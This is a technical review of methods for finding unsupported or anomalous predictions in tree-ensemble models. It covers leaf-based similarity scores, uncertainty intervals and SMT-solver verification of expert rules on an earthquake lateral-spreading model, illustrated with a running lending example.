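*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) calls the list of leaves a case reaches its output configuration. The leaves in each configuration overlap in one box of the input space, and the model's prediction is constant within that box.

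Most of these boxes contain no training cases. Devos and colleagues counted the possible boxes for XGBoost models of Californian house prices, using data with eight features and about 20,600 rows. Six trees of depth five produced 62,248 boxes, and eight trees produced 385,214. Even if every row were in a different box, about 95% of the boxes in the larger model would be empty. With hundreds of trees, many ordinary new cases will also reach a combination of leaves that no training case reaches, so the check has to allow partial matches.

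### Forest proximity and the OC-score

Forest proximity is the share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf. Breiman and Cutler described it in their 2002 manual for random forests, and it works for boosted trees too. For M trees:

proximity(x, x′) = (number of trees in which x and x′ reach the same leaf) / M

The OC-score of Devos and colleagues counts the trees in which the leaves differ and takes the smallest count over a set of reference cases:

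OC-score(x) = minimum over reference cases x′ of M × (1 − proximity(x, x′))

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the correctly classified training cases through the model and store each one's leaf number in every tree.
2. Run the new case through the model and record its predicted class and its leaf numbers.
3. Compare the new case with every stored case of the predicted class, and count the trees in which their leaves differ.
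4. Take the smallest count as the score, and flag the case if the score exceeds a threshold.

A score of 0 means that some training case reaches exactly the same leaves, so the model gives both cases the same prediction. Therefore, if a prediction is more extreme than every prediction the model makes for its training cases, its score is at least 1. The 95% prediction for the lender's empty cell, for example, has a score of 50.

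Like the dissimilarity index, the score depends on a single nearest case. If the lender once mistakenly approved a borrower with high debt and high rent who then defaulted, the score for the whole cell drops from 50 to 0. If the borrower repaid, the model has misclassified the case, so it is not in the reference set and the score stays at 50. To measure support alone, a user could keep all training cases in the reference set and count how many fall within a chosen leaf distance, as the local point density does with ordinary distances.

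Scoring a case takes one comparison of small integers for each tree and reference case, so scoring one loan applicant with 100 trees and 100,000 past loans takes ten million comparisons. If no tree has more than 256 leaves, ordinary processors can compare 32 reference cases at once, and Devos and colleagues needed less than 0.2 milliseconds per case on six of eight data sets.

They also found that using a random tenth of the reference cases detected manipulated inputs almost as well as using the full set. On their largest data set, this cut the time by 97%. Sampling is riskier when checking support, because a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing every training case in a region that contains five.

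### Tests on manipulated inputs

Devos and colleagues designed the score to detect evasion attacks, in which someone changes a case slightly so that the model misclassifies it. They reasoned that such changes push a case into an unusual combination of leaves. To test this, they trained XGBoost models, random forests and GROOT forests, which are designed to resist such attacks, on eight data sets. For each model they mixed 2,000 unmodified test cases with 2,000 manipulated ones, 500 from each of four attack methods.

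Two of the methods look for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and the cases they produce usually have a predicted probability close to 50%. The other two produce confident misclassifications. The table gives each score's AUC for telling manipulated cases from unmodified ones with XGBoost, averaged over the data sets.

| Score | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
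| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Closeness of the prediction to 50% | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Spread of feature attributions | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The last two rows show general methods for finding outliers that don't use the model. The local outlier factor flags cases in sparse surroundings, and an isolation forest flags cases that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The OC-score was the only method that worked well on both kinds of attack. Its average AUC on individual data sets ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for XGBoost, 0.91 to 1.00 for random forests and 0.85 to 0.99 for GROOT.

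These results are promising for confident errors, but neither this study nor its earlier version tested naturally occurring cases from empty regions. A manipulated input is usually very close to a real case. The earlier version, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), reports that the median smallest successful change for XGBoost shifted no feature by more than 0.1% to 3% of its range, depending on the data set. Such small changes give outlier methods little to detect. These methods did better on three data sets with few features when the changes were larger, which Devos and colleagues attribute to those inputs lying far from the training data. Applicants from an empty region may also lie far from the training data, so the methods could rank differently for them.

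An attacker also searches for inputs that change many leaves. When Devos and colleagues made random changes of the same size, far fewer leaves differed. Applicants from an empty region don't come from such a search, so their scores may be lower than those in the experiments.

Devos and colleagues also prove that cases with rare configurations have higher scores on average than other cases. The proof assumes that no two splits in the ensemble are identical and that, at every leaf distance, reference cases are scarcer around a rare configuration than around a common one. The second assumption is close to the conclusion, so the theorem adds little evidence about real gaps.

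The 2022 paper acknowledges that setting the threshold may be difficult in practice. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the OC-score with their own method on four sets of network and vehicle traffic. They tuned both methods' thresholds extensively, and the best values for the OC-score varied widely.

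| Model | Best threshold | Accuracy with the OC-score |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted, 50 trees of depth 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Boosted, 25 trees of depth 5 | 1 | 97% |
| Random forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 13 | 98% |
| Random forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 10 | 56% |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had an interest in the outcome, since they were comparing the score with their own method, which reached at least 98% in all four cases. Still, two poor results out of four suggest that the score does not work equally well everywhere. The forests probably have higher thresholds because their trees are deeper and so have smaller leaves, which means that even an ordinary case shares fewer leaves with any given training case. A threshold set for one model therefore can't be reused for another.

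### The training cases behind a prediction

The same comparison can show a user which training cases are most similar to a new one. Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, use it to estimate the uncertainty of boosted models' numerical predictions. Their method, IBUG, counts the trees in which each training case shares a leaf with the new case and selects the k cases with the highest counts. It then centres a distribution on the model's prediction and takes the variance from the outcomes of those k cases. It uses held-out data to choose k and correct the variance.

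Brophy and Lowd tested IBUG on 21 real data sets and one synthetic one, using ten random splits of each. They scored how closely the predicted distributions matched the actual outcomes and counted statistically clear differences.

| IBUG compared with | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| PGBM, which estimates a variance in each leaf | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| CatBoost with virtual ensembles | 9 | 5 | 8 |

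Averaging IBUG with the CatBoost method did better than the CatBoost method alone on 18 data sets and worse on two. The methods apparently capture different parts of the uncertainty. But all the splits were random, so these results do not show how IBUG's distributions perform in regions without training data.

In the lender's empty cell, IBUG's list of neighbours is useful but its distribution is not. For an applicant with high debt and high rent, the closest cases are 200 borrowers who each share a leaf with the applicant in half the trees. A loan officer reading the list will see that 100 had high debt and low rent, 100 had low debt and high rent, and none had both. The list should include the share of trees in which each borrower reaches the same leaf as the applicant, because IBUG returns k neighbours however dissimilar they are.

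In the numerical version of the example, the boosted model predicts 20 for the empty cell, but all 200 of these neighbours have an outcome of 10. If k is at most 200, the neighbours' variance is zero. IBUG then substitutes the smallest positive variance it found on held-out data, producing a narrow distribution around 20.

A better warning is a large difference between the prediction and the neighbours' average outcome. Here the prediction is 20 and the average is 10. In the version with defaults, they are 95% and 60%. In the filled cells, the two agree if k is at most 100. A large difference doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong, because the two effects may really add up, but it shows that the prediction doesn't come from the outcomes of similar cases.

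IBUG's running time depends on the number of trees and on how many training cases share each leaf. Some LightGBM leaves held more than half the data. Brophy and Lowd found that using only the first trees, sometimes as few as 1% to 5% of the total, had little effect on the predicted distributions. But a support check that uses only the first trees can miss a gap in the data. In the lender's model, the first tree splits on debt, so with that tree alone, an applicant from the empty cell shares a leaf with 100 high-debt borrowers.

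Leaf similarity can also be used to divide the training data into groups. Sudjianto (2026) did this for an XGBoost model of Californian house prices in *Trees Are Kernels*, a post that promotes the author's own software. The model explained about 85% of the variation in prices over the whole test set, but only 67% within the worst of five groups. Part of that drop may be because prices vary less within a group. The groups can show where a model predicts poorly in regions that have data, but they can't cover regions that have none.

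### Intervals for leaf values and attributions

Leaf counts are also the basis of a proposal by Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. It replaces each leaf's probability with an interval that is wider when the leaf holds fewer cases. Suppose n of a leaf's N training cases are positive, and imagine m further cases with unknown outcomes. All of them might be negative or all might be positive, so the leaf's probability lies between

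n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m)

With m = 2, a leaf whose only case is positive gets an interval from 33% to 100%, while a leaf with 60 positives among 100 cases gets 58.8% to 60.8%.

Zhu and colleagues use these intervals to test explanations of predictions. Shapley attributions, or SHAP values, divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. The user chooses a total number of imagined cases, and an algorithm places them in whichever leaves change a given attribution most. For one patient in a diabetes data set, with two imagined cases, the attribution ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so it is unclear from the data which feature mattered more.

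Neither kind of interval would reveal the lender's empty cell. In every tree of a depth-two forest, an applicant with high debt and high rent reaches a leaf with 60 defaults among 100 borrowers. Adding two imagined cases to each of these leaves gives a forest interval of 58.8% to 60.8%, the same as for an applicant with high debt and low rent.

The attributions are just as stable. In a single depth-two tree that splits on debt first, the prediction of 60% is 16.7 points above the average of 43.3%, and debt and rent each account for 8.3 of those points. With two imagined cases, the attribution for debt ranges only from 7.5 to 8.9 points.

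Boosted trees need a different calculation, because their leaf values are corrections to the log-odds rather than shares of positive cases. One way to apply the same idea is to add two borrowers with unknown outcomes to each filled cell and refit the model. The prediction for the empty cell then ranges only from 94% to 96%.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the intervals don't measure support. They compared the width of each attribution's interval with how much the attribution varied over 100 retrained models. On four data sets, the average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. For a forest, the intervals can therefore substitute for retraining and take less computation, but resampling doesn't reveal the empty cell either. The forests' intervals also tended to be narrower for more confident predictions, with correlations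 of −0.46 to −0.74, so an unsupported confident prediction is likely to have a narrow interval.

Zhu and colleagues mention another version that could detect the gap. In principle, one can rewrite a forest as a single large tree whose leaves are the boxes where the original leaves overlap. The box for high debt and high rent would have N = 0, and a single imagined case would widen its interval to the full range of 0% to 100%. But most boxes of an ordinary ensemble contain no training case, so this version would give that same interval almost everywhere. Zhu and colleagues reject it because building the large tree can take too much computation, and instead place the imagined cases in each tree separately.

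### Leaf similarity and distances compared

Unlike ordinary distances, leaf similarity hardly depends on a feature's scale, so using income or its logarithm makes little difference. It is also unaffected by irrelevant columns, as long as no tree splits on them. Deep forests often split on irrelevant columns by chance, so this advantage is clearer for shallow boosted trees.

The disadvantage is that the comparison ignores any difference between values that fall on the same side of every split. The next table shows four applicants, assuming that each is otherwise similar to past borrowers and that every split on income lies in the middle of the gap between 20,000 and 80,000.

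| Applicant | Range of each feature | Distance to the nearest borrower | Trees in which the leaves differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and high rent | within range | large | about half |
| Debt of 4,000,000, low rent | out of range | large | none |
| Income of 45,000, in the gap | within range | large | none |
| Unusual values in 20 columns the model never uses | within range | large | none |

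The leaf comparison fails completely for the debt of 4,000,000 because no threshold lies beyond the observed range, but a range check detects the problem. Detecting the income in the gap requires a distance or a count, since the applicant shares every leaf with a borrower who earns 20,000. The fourth applicant is the one case where a score of zero may be the better answer, provided that the unused columns have no effect on default.

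The result for high debt and high rent also depends on how the trees split. If every tree in a boosted model of depth two splits on debt first, the applicant shares every leaf with the borrowers who have high debt and low rent, so the OC-score is 0. With one-split trees, the same training data give a score equal to half the number of trees. The leaf comparison therefore detects the gap when the model combines leaves from different groups of borrowers, but misses it when the applicant falls in the same leaves as one of those groups.

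## Searching the whole input space for unsupported predictions

Leaf and distance checks evaluate individual inputs. A lender can run them on each new applicant, but before deployment it may want to know whether any possible applicant would get a confident prediction that the data don't support. A program can in principle answer this exactly for a tree ensemble by searching the whole input space, because the model divides that space into a finite number of boxes, each with one fixed output.

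The user first has to write a specification, which is a rule for what the model may predict. An input for which the model breaks this rule is a counterexample. For instance, the lender could require that no applicant with high debt and high rent gets a default probability above 90%. The boosted model with one-split trees breaks this rule because it predicts 95% for such an applicant.

### Four rules for a model of earthquake damage

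In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar checks such rules on data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The shaking liquefied wet soil, and in many places the ground slid sideways towards a free face, which is an open edge such as a riverbank. Engineers call this lateral spreading. The data cover 7,291 sites, and 42% of them count as spreading because remote sensing showed a movement of more than 0.3 metres. Each site has four features:

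| Feature | Range in the data |
|---|---|
| Depth of the groundwater | 0.37 to 6.05 m |
| Distance to the nearest free face | 0 to 3.29 km |
| Slope of the ground | 0 to 10.92% |
| Peak shaking, as a multiple of gravity (g) | 0.33 to 0.57 g |

Kumar trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth five on 80% of the sites. It classified 82.5% of the remaining sites correctly. The model predicts spreading when its log-odds are above 0, and Kumar wrote four rules for it:

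| Rule | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Groundwater deeper than 5 m | No prediction of spreading |
| B | Two sites that differ only in shaking | The site with stronger shaking has log-odds at least as high |
| C | Distance above 2.5 km and shaking below 0.35 g | No prediction of spreading |
| D | As in C, and slope below 0.1% | No prediction of spreading |

Rule A rests on an earlier finding that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface when the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres. Rule B follows from soil mechanics. For rule C, Kumar chose a distance beyond the furthest documented spreading in Christchurch and a level of shaking below 0.37 g, the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading. Only four training sites meet rule C's condition and only one meets rule D's, and none of them spread. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D, so D only shows whether a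 violation of C persists on flat ground. Kumar treats the thresholds as local engineering limits that users elsewhere would have to set for their own area.

### From trees to a formula

To search the model, Kumar turns each tree into a nested if-then-else expression. A tree that splits on shaking and then on slope or shaking again becomes

If(shaking < 0.42, If(slope < 0.05, w₁, w₂), If(shaking < 0.48, w₃, w₄))

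where w₁ to w₄ are the leaf values. The sum of all 100 expressions and the model's starting value is a single formula for the log-odds, with 2,380 leaf values in it. Small errors in this step would invalidate the result. XGBoost stores the starting value separately from the trees, and a formula without it would be wrong by the same amount everywhere. XGBoost also works with rounded 32-bit numbers while the solver is exact, so Kumar rounded the thresholds in the same way. He then ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm its output.

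Each rule has the form "for every input, P is true". Such a statement is false exactly when there is an input for which P is false, so the solver looks for that input. For rule C, the query is:

Is there an input with distance > 2.5, shaking < 0.35 and log-odds > 0?

The solver answers "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists, and returns one as a counterexample. It answers "unsat" if no such input exists, which proves the rule for the whole search domain. Kumar used Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems, which combine logical conditions with arithmetic. Every condition in the query compares a feature with a constant, and every output is a sum of constants, so the solver always reaches one of the two answers, though it may take a long time.

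The search domain is close to the observed range of each feature and contains all but two of the sites. Kumar notes that the guarantees don't apply outside this domain. This restriction matters less for trees than for other models, because tree predictions are constant beyond the last threshold.

Kumar illustrates the method with two small trees. The first uses groundwater and shaking:

| Groundwater | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
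|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 m | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m or more | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The second tree adds 0.2 for sites less than 1 km from a free face and −0.3 for all others. To check rule A, the solver looks for a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres and a positive sum. The condition on groundwater rules out the first row, which leaves four sums:

| Distance | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
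|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 km | 0.1 (52%) | 0.25 (56%) |
| 1 km or more | −0.4 (40%) | −0.25 (44%) |

Two of the sums are positive, so the answer is sat. Kumar's counterexample has groundwater at 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g, which gives 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. If the second tree added −0.1 instead of 0.2 for nearby sites, the largest sum would be −0.05 and the answer would be unsat. A model with 100 trees has far too many sums to list, but the solver can discard many of them at once, as it did here with the first row.

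### A violation five metres wide

The XGBoost model breaks all four rules, and the solver needed less than a second for each. For rule B, it found a site where an increase in shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowers the log-odds by 0.15. The counterexamples to the other rules are single inputs:

| Rule | Groundwater | Distance | Slope | Shaking | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
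| A | 5.001 m | 1.35 km | 1.58% | 0.37 g | 0.065 | 52% |
| C | 1.73 m | 2.501 km | 0.05% | 0.33 g | 0.169 | 54% |
| D | 1.72 m | 2.501 km | 0.05% | 0.33 g | 0.169 | 54% |

Kumar also looked for violations of rule C by testing the model on regular grids. The finest grid had 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points, of which 32.6 million met the rule's condition. Searching it took 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. According to Kumar, the violation occurs only at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km and on slopes below 0.05%. The grid's distance values are 16.5 metres apart, and the first one above 2.5 km is 2.513 km, so none of its points fall in that range.

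The comparison somewhat understates what testing can do. The grid has many points but tries only 200 different distances. A random sample of 1.6 billion points would include about 11,600 within those 5 metres and on a slope below 0.05%. Some would probably reveal the violation, unless it also covers only a very narrow range of groundwater and shaking values. With only four features, a program could even test one point in every cell between neighbouring thresholds. The 100 trees have 2,280 splits, which make at most about 106 billion cells, and testing them all at the speed of Kumar's grid would take about three and a half hours. With 20 features, the same number of splits could make more than 10⁴¹ cells, and a solver would be the only practical way to get a proof.

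Kumar says the ensemble violates rule C because it "accumulates positive contributions" where training data are sparse. The same mechanism produced the 95% prediction in the lender's empty cell, but the evidence for it here is weak because the 54% prediction is barely above the limit and Kumar does not break it down into contributions.

The violation starts at the rule's limit of 2.5 km and ends 5 metres further out, which suggests a simpler explanation. Most likely, a leaf boundary lies near 2.505 km because of where the training sites are, and a leaf fitted to closer sites extends slightly past the round number in the rule. If so, the model would obey the rule with a limit of 2.51 km. Kumar did not test other limits for this rule.

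His explanation may still be partly right. A leaf in a boosted model can have a positive value only if it contains a positive case. If every training site that spread had shaking of at least 0.37 g, every positive contribution to the prediction at 0.33 g comes from a leaf that also contains more strongly shaken sites. The prediction would then have no direct support, although it is not confident.

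### A confident prediction and its attributions

Another counterexample to rule A looks much more like the lender's case. It has groundwater at 5.65 metres, and the model predicts spreading with a probability of 91%. For this input Kumar does give each feature's Shapley attribution. The attributions and the total imply average log-odds of −0.37, so the prediction builds up as follows:

| Step | Change | Log-odds | Probability |
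|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | −0.37 | 41% |
| Distance of 1.21 km | +1.67 | 1.30 | 79% |
| Shaking of 0.51 g | +0.61 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Slope of 4.86% | +0.52 | 2.43 | 92% |
| Groundwater at 5.65 m | −0.12 | 2.31 | 91% |

Three contributions add up, and groundwater, the only feature that should have prevented the prediction, hardly lowers it. Kumar points out that an engineer who saw these attributions would probably find the prediction reasonable, since groundwater has the smallest one. The attributions correctly show that the model makes little use of groundwater here, but only someone who already had rule A in mind would see this as a fault.

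We can't tell whether the 91% is unsupported, because Kumar doesn't report how many training sites lie near this input or whether they spread. If several sites with deep groundwater and strong shaking did spread, the prediction has support and the rule conflicts with the data. If there were no such sites, contributions added up to a high prediction in an empty region. A pair count for groundwater and shaking, or a list of the training sites that share most leaves with this input, would help distinguish these cases.

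### The worst case in a region

A solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, which is not necessarily the worst. Kumar reports three counterexamples to rule A with its limit of 5 metres, with probabilities of 52%, 80% and 91%. He also repeated the check with seven limits from 3 to 6 metres. The model broke the rule every time, so this violation, unlike that of rule C, doesn't depend on the exact limit. With a limit of 3 metres, the solver returned a counterexample with log-odds of 0.131, and with 3.5 metres it returned one with log-odds of 1.405. The second input also has groundwater deeper than 3 metres, so the first search could have returned it too.

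To find the most extreme prediction, the user has to maximise the log-odds over the region. One way is to repeat the query with different limits. If the solver finds an input with log-odds above 2 but none above 6, the user next tries 4, and each answer halves the range that contains the maximum. Ten queries, counting the one at 4, narrow that range to about 0.004.

*Veritas*, a search program by Devos, Meert and Davis, tightens a lower and an upper bound on the ensemble's maximum output as it runs. The lower bound is the highest output found so far, and the upper bound is a value that the output cannot exceed for any input. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), which describes the program, measures the remaining gap between the bounds on sets of 360 random problems, with trees of depth three to eight. A user who only needs to know that no log-odds in the region exceed 3 can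 stop the search once the upper bound falls below 3.

Finding the maximum for one-split trees doesn't require a solver. Each tree uses a single feature, so the user can find each feature's largest total contribution within the region and add these together. For the lender's applicants with high debt and high rent, this gives the log-odds of 3.01 from the original example.

Users can also use maximisation to search for unsupported confident predictions without an expert rule for each region. The user lists the empty cells from the pair counts and has the program find the highest and lowest log-odds in each. The user can then rank the cells by how confident the predictions in them become, which none of the coverage checks allow. A cell where predictions reach 95% is more urgent than one where they stay between 30% and 60%.

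### Sparse data or a missing feature

The same data can produce implausible predictions for a different reason. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained a model on the four features above and site elevation. The model adds up one curve for each feature and one table for each pair of features. Its groundwater curve lowers the predicted risk when the water is less than 0.7 metres below the surface. This contradicts soil mechanics, because shallow groundwater leaves more soil wet enough to liquefy.

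Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only two of them spread. The table for groundwater and shaking has a similar flaw. Where the groundwater is shallower than 1.2 metres and the shaking exceeds 0.51 g, the table subtracts 0.7 from the log-odds, which halves the odds of spreading. Only two of the 35 sites in that region spread. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that something outside the five features, such as the type of soil, probably kept the other sites in place.

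Chance alone probably does not explain why so few of the 21 sites spread. If each had spread with the overall probability of 42%, two or fewer would have done so only about 0.1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the sites are independent, but neighbouring sites often share the same soil, so the 21 sites may amount to a few patches of firm ground.

Unlike in the lender's empty cell, the model has cases in this region and fits them, and its prediction is wrong only for sites whose soil differs from theirs. Adding more sites on the same kind of ground would make the model more confident in the wrong pattern, but measuring the soil could correct it. There is some evidence that soil measurements help. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (2024), the same researchers found that soil characteristics from cone penetration tests, in which a probe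 measures the resistance of the ground, were important to an XGBoost model's predictions.

Kumar credits the work on curves and tables with identifying sparse data as the root cause of his counterexamples, but the connection is loose. That work concerns a different type of model and a different part of the input space, and its model errs in the opposite direction, predicting too little spreading.

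Kumar also traces an unexpected effect of shaking in the 2024 model to sparse data at weak shaking and large distances. The 2024 paper's abstract reports the effect without giving a cause, and its introduction warns only in general terms that models may fail under conditions unlike their training data. Kumar's counterexample to rule B lies between 0.42 g and 0.52 g, so weak shaking can't explain it. Hsiao and colleagues' curve for shaking also drops sharply above 0.51 g, where most of the sites with shallow groundwater did not spread. A missing soil feature therefore explains the violation of rule B at least as well as sparse data does.

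The 2024 paper also reports reassuring test results. The model wrongly predicted spreading at 67 of the 975 test sites, never with a probability above 96%. A third of these false alarms had probabilities between 50% and 60%. But the test sites came from a random split, so these results provide little evidence about confident predictions in regions that the data don't cover.

### Counterexamples that nobody will meet

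A common objection to exhaustive search is that its counterexamples may never occur in practice. For example, a site between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, on almost level ground and with the weakest shaking in the data, is a minor concern. With more features, a solver has even more ways to combine values that never occur together.

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, and Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address this objection for that problem in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features get opposite predictions. The user can require both predictions to be confident, for example at least 90% for one input and at most 10% for the other. On images of handwritten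 digits, an ordinary search produced two shapeless blobs, which the model classified as a 3 and an 8. A search that stayed close to the data produced a recognisable 3 that the model classified as an 8 after changes to 20 pixels, which is much better evidence of a weakness.

Varshney and colleagues use two methods to keep the search close to the data. In the first, the solver prefers inputs with common feature values. It computes the share of training cases in each interval between neighbouring thresholds and multiplies the shares over all features. This treats the features as independent, which is exactly the wrong assumption for an unfamiliar combination. In the lender's table, two thirds of borrowers have low debt and two thirds have low rent:

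| Debt | Rent | Product of the shares | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 44% | 33% |
| high | low | 22% | 33% |
| low | high | 22% | 33% |
| high | high | 11% | 0% |

Although the empty cell holds no borrowers, the method treats it as half as common as its neighbours. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when features depend strongly on one another.

Their second method deals with combinations directly. A solver looks for cavities, their term for boxes that contain no training cases, and the main search then has to avoid them. A cavity sets a lower and an upper limit on each of a few features, using thresholds from the model itself. The solver gives priority to large cavities. It starts with those that limit one feature and then moves on to two or more, up to a maximum that the user sets. For the lender, it would find the box with high debt and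 high rent, and every later answer would have to satisfy the condition "debt is low or rent is low".

This makes the counterexamples more realistic, but it also removes the regions where unsupported predictions occur. A lender who runs such a search would never learn about the 95%. If the lender later accepts applicants it used to turn away, those inputs are no longer unrealistic. A better way to use the cavities for finding unsupported predictions is to keep the list of boxes and search for the most confident prediction inside each one. The boxes have an advantage over pair counts here because their edges coincide with the model's thresholds and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins.

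### Sudden reversals

A search can also look for a suspicious pattern without any rule from an expert. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as a place where the output rises and falls again, or falls and rises again, while one feature increases by a small amount. An admissions model has a glitch if it rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. For three inputs x⁻ < x < x⁺ that differ in one feature, the size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

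size = min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of a malignant tumour drops and then recovers as a measure of deformed cells increases slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly.

They conjecture that most glitches come from a lack of training data in parts of the input space, but say they have not tested this. The peaks around isolated cases in a deep random forest are glitches of this kind, but a peak is narrower where the data are denser. The lone defaulter's peak was one year wide among close neighbours and 25 years wide among distant ones. If the jumps are equal, the glitch in the sparse region is one twenty-fifth the size of the other. A search for the largest glitches would therefore tend to find the one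 in the denser region first. The lender's empty cell has no glitch, because the prediction only goes up as debt or rent increases.

One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how often a fragile prediction lacks nearby cases. An existing tool searched the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points for a model with 22 features, and found 258 points where a tiny change in the input flips the predicted class. For 35 of these points, the nearby training cases also had different outcomes, so a flip is unsurprising. For 137, the nearby training cases all had the same outcome. The other 86 had fewer than two training cases nearby, so there were no outcomes to compare. But the neighbourhoods were extremely small, so many of those 86 points may have had training cases just outside them.

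### Counting regions

One counterexample shows that a problem exists but not how widespread it is. To measure that, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the affected regions. Every input falls on one side of each threshold in the model, and each possible combination of sides defines a region with a fixed output. A region is sensitive if a limited change in the chosen features leads to another region whose output differs by more than a set amount.

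In their example, two trees use the thresholds 3 and 4 for one feature and 2 and 3 for the other, dividing the input space into 3 × 3 = 9 regions. In one place, crossing the threshold of 3 on the first feature changes the output from 70 to −15, a change of 85. No other single crossing on that feature changes it by more than 80, so two of the nine regions are sensitive, one on each side of the threshold.

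Larger models have too many regions to count one at a time. The program, XCount, fixes the chosen features at one pair of settings, removes the branches that have become unreachable and represents the rest as a compact diagram that makes counting easy. It repeats this for every pair of settings and draws random samples to avoid counting a region twice. With the parameters used in the main experiments, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. Where exact counts were available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of them.

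Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Such a limit would be hard to interpret because it gives every region the same weight. A strip 5 metres wide counts as much as a box with a thousand borrowers. In an ensemble of ordinary size, nearly all regions contain no training cases, so the percentage mostly describes empty regions. It could help identify unsupported predictions if it counted only confident predictions in those regions, but XCount does not separate them from the rest.

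Their case study has a similar problem. They trained models on census data with increasing L1 penalties and found that the number of sensitive regions fell while accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign of less overfitting, but a penalty pulls all outputs together, so fewer pairs of regions differ by more than a fixed amount. The L1 penalty in the lender's example likewise lowered the prediction for the empty cell without adding any support for it.

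### What an exhaustive search costs

These searches build on work from 2016, when Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed how to write a tree ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. They used it to find the smallest change to an input that flips the prediction. Later tools made other kinds of search possible. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built one for safety-critical systems, and Sato and colleagues developed a way to extract ranges of inputs that violate a rule. A user can turn these ranges into a filter that stops such inputs before they reach the model.

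The choice of solver greatly affects how long the search takes. Chandra and colleagues gave the same glitch queries to Z3 and to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. On one model with eight features, Gurobi took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149 seconds. On two models with 22 features, Gurobi finished every query, while Z3 finished none within the 5,000-second limit. Kumar's queries ran quickly in Z3, probably because his model has only four features. Even so, one of his queries, on a model made of curves and tables, took 1,331 seconds.

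How a user phrases the query also affects how long the proof takes. Rule B compares two inputs, so the formula needs two copies of the model. For a version of the model trained to obey rule B, the direct proof took 480 seconds. Kumar also checked each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, the sum can't fall either. But the sum may never fall even if one tree's output does, so failing this check doesn't prove that the model breaks rule B.

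No known method is fast for every tree ensemble. Varshney and colleagues prove that the sensitivity problem is NP-hard even for one-split trees, so a method guaranteed to be fast would also quickly solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. Their proof uses the puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a tree that adds it to the output if a certain feature is on. One more tree adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on a final feature. That feature can change the sign of the output only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Finding the sensitive inputs therefore solves the puzzle, which becomes very hard for long lists of large numbers.

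Practical models are often easier than the worst case, as the reported limits show.

| Search | Size of the models | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, four rules | 100 trees of depth 5, four features | under 1 second per rule |
| Chandra and colleagues, glitches | up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, hundreds of features | most queries within about 1.5 hours |
| Varshney and colleagues, sensitivity | up to 800 trees of depth 8 | about ten times faster than earlier tools |
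| Naik and colleagues, region counts | 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 | 1,552 of 3,194 counts within 30 minutes |

Counting is the most demanding task. In tests by Naik and colleagues, XCount completed fewer than half of the counts for models with more than 400 thresholds, and the next best program completed only 721 of the 3,194 counts overall. Counting would probably be infeasible for Kumar's model, which has up to 2,280 different thresholds.

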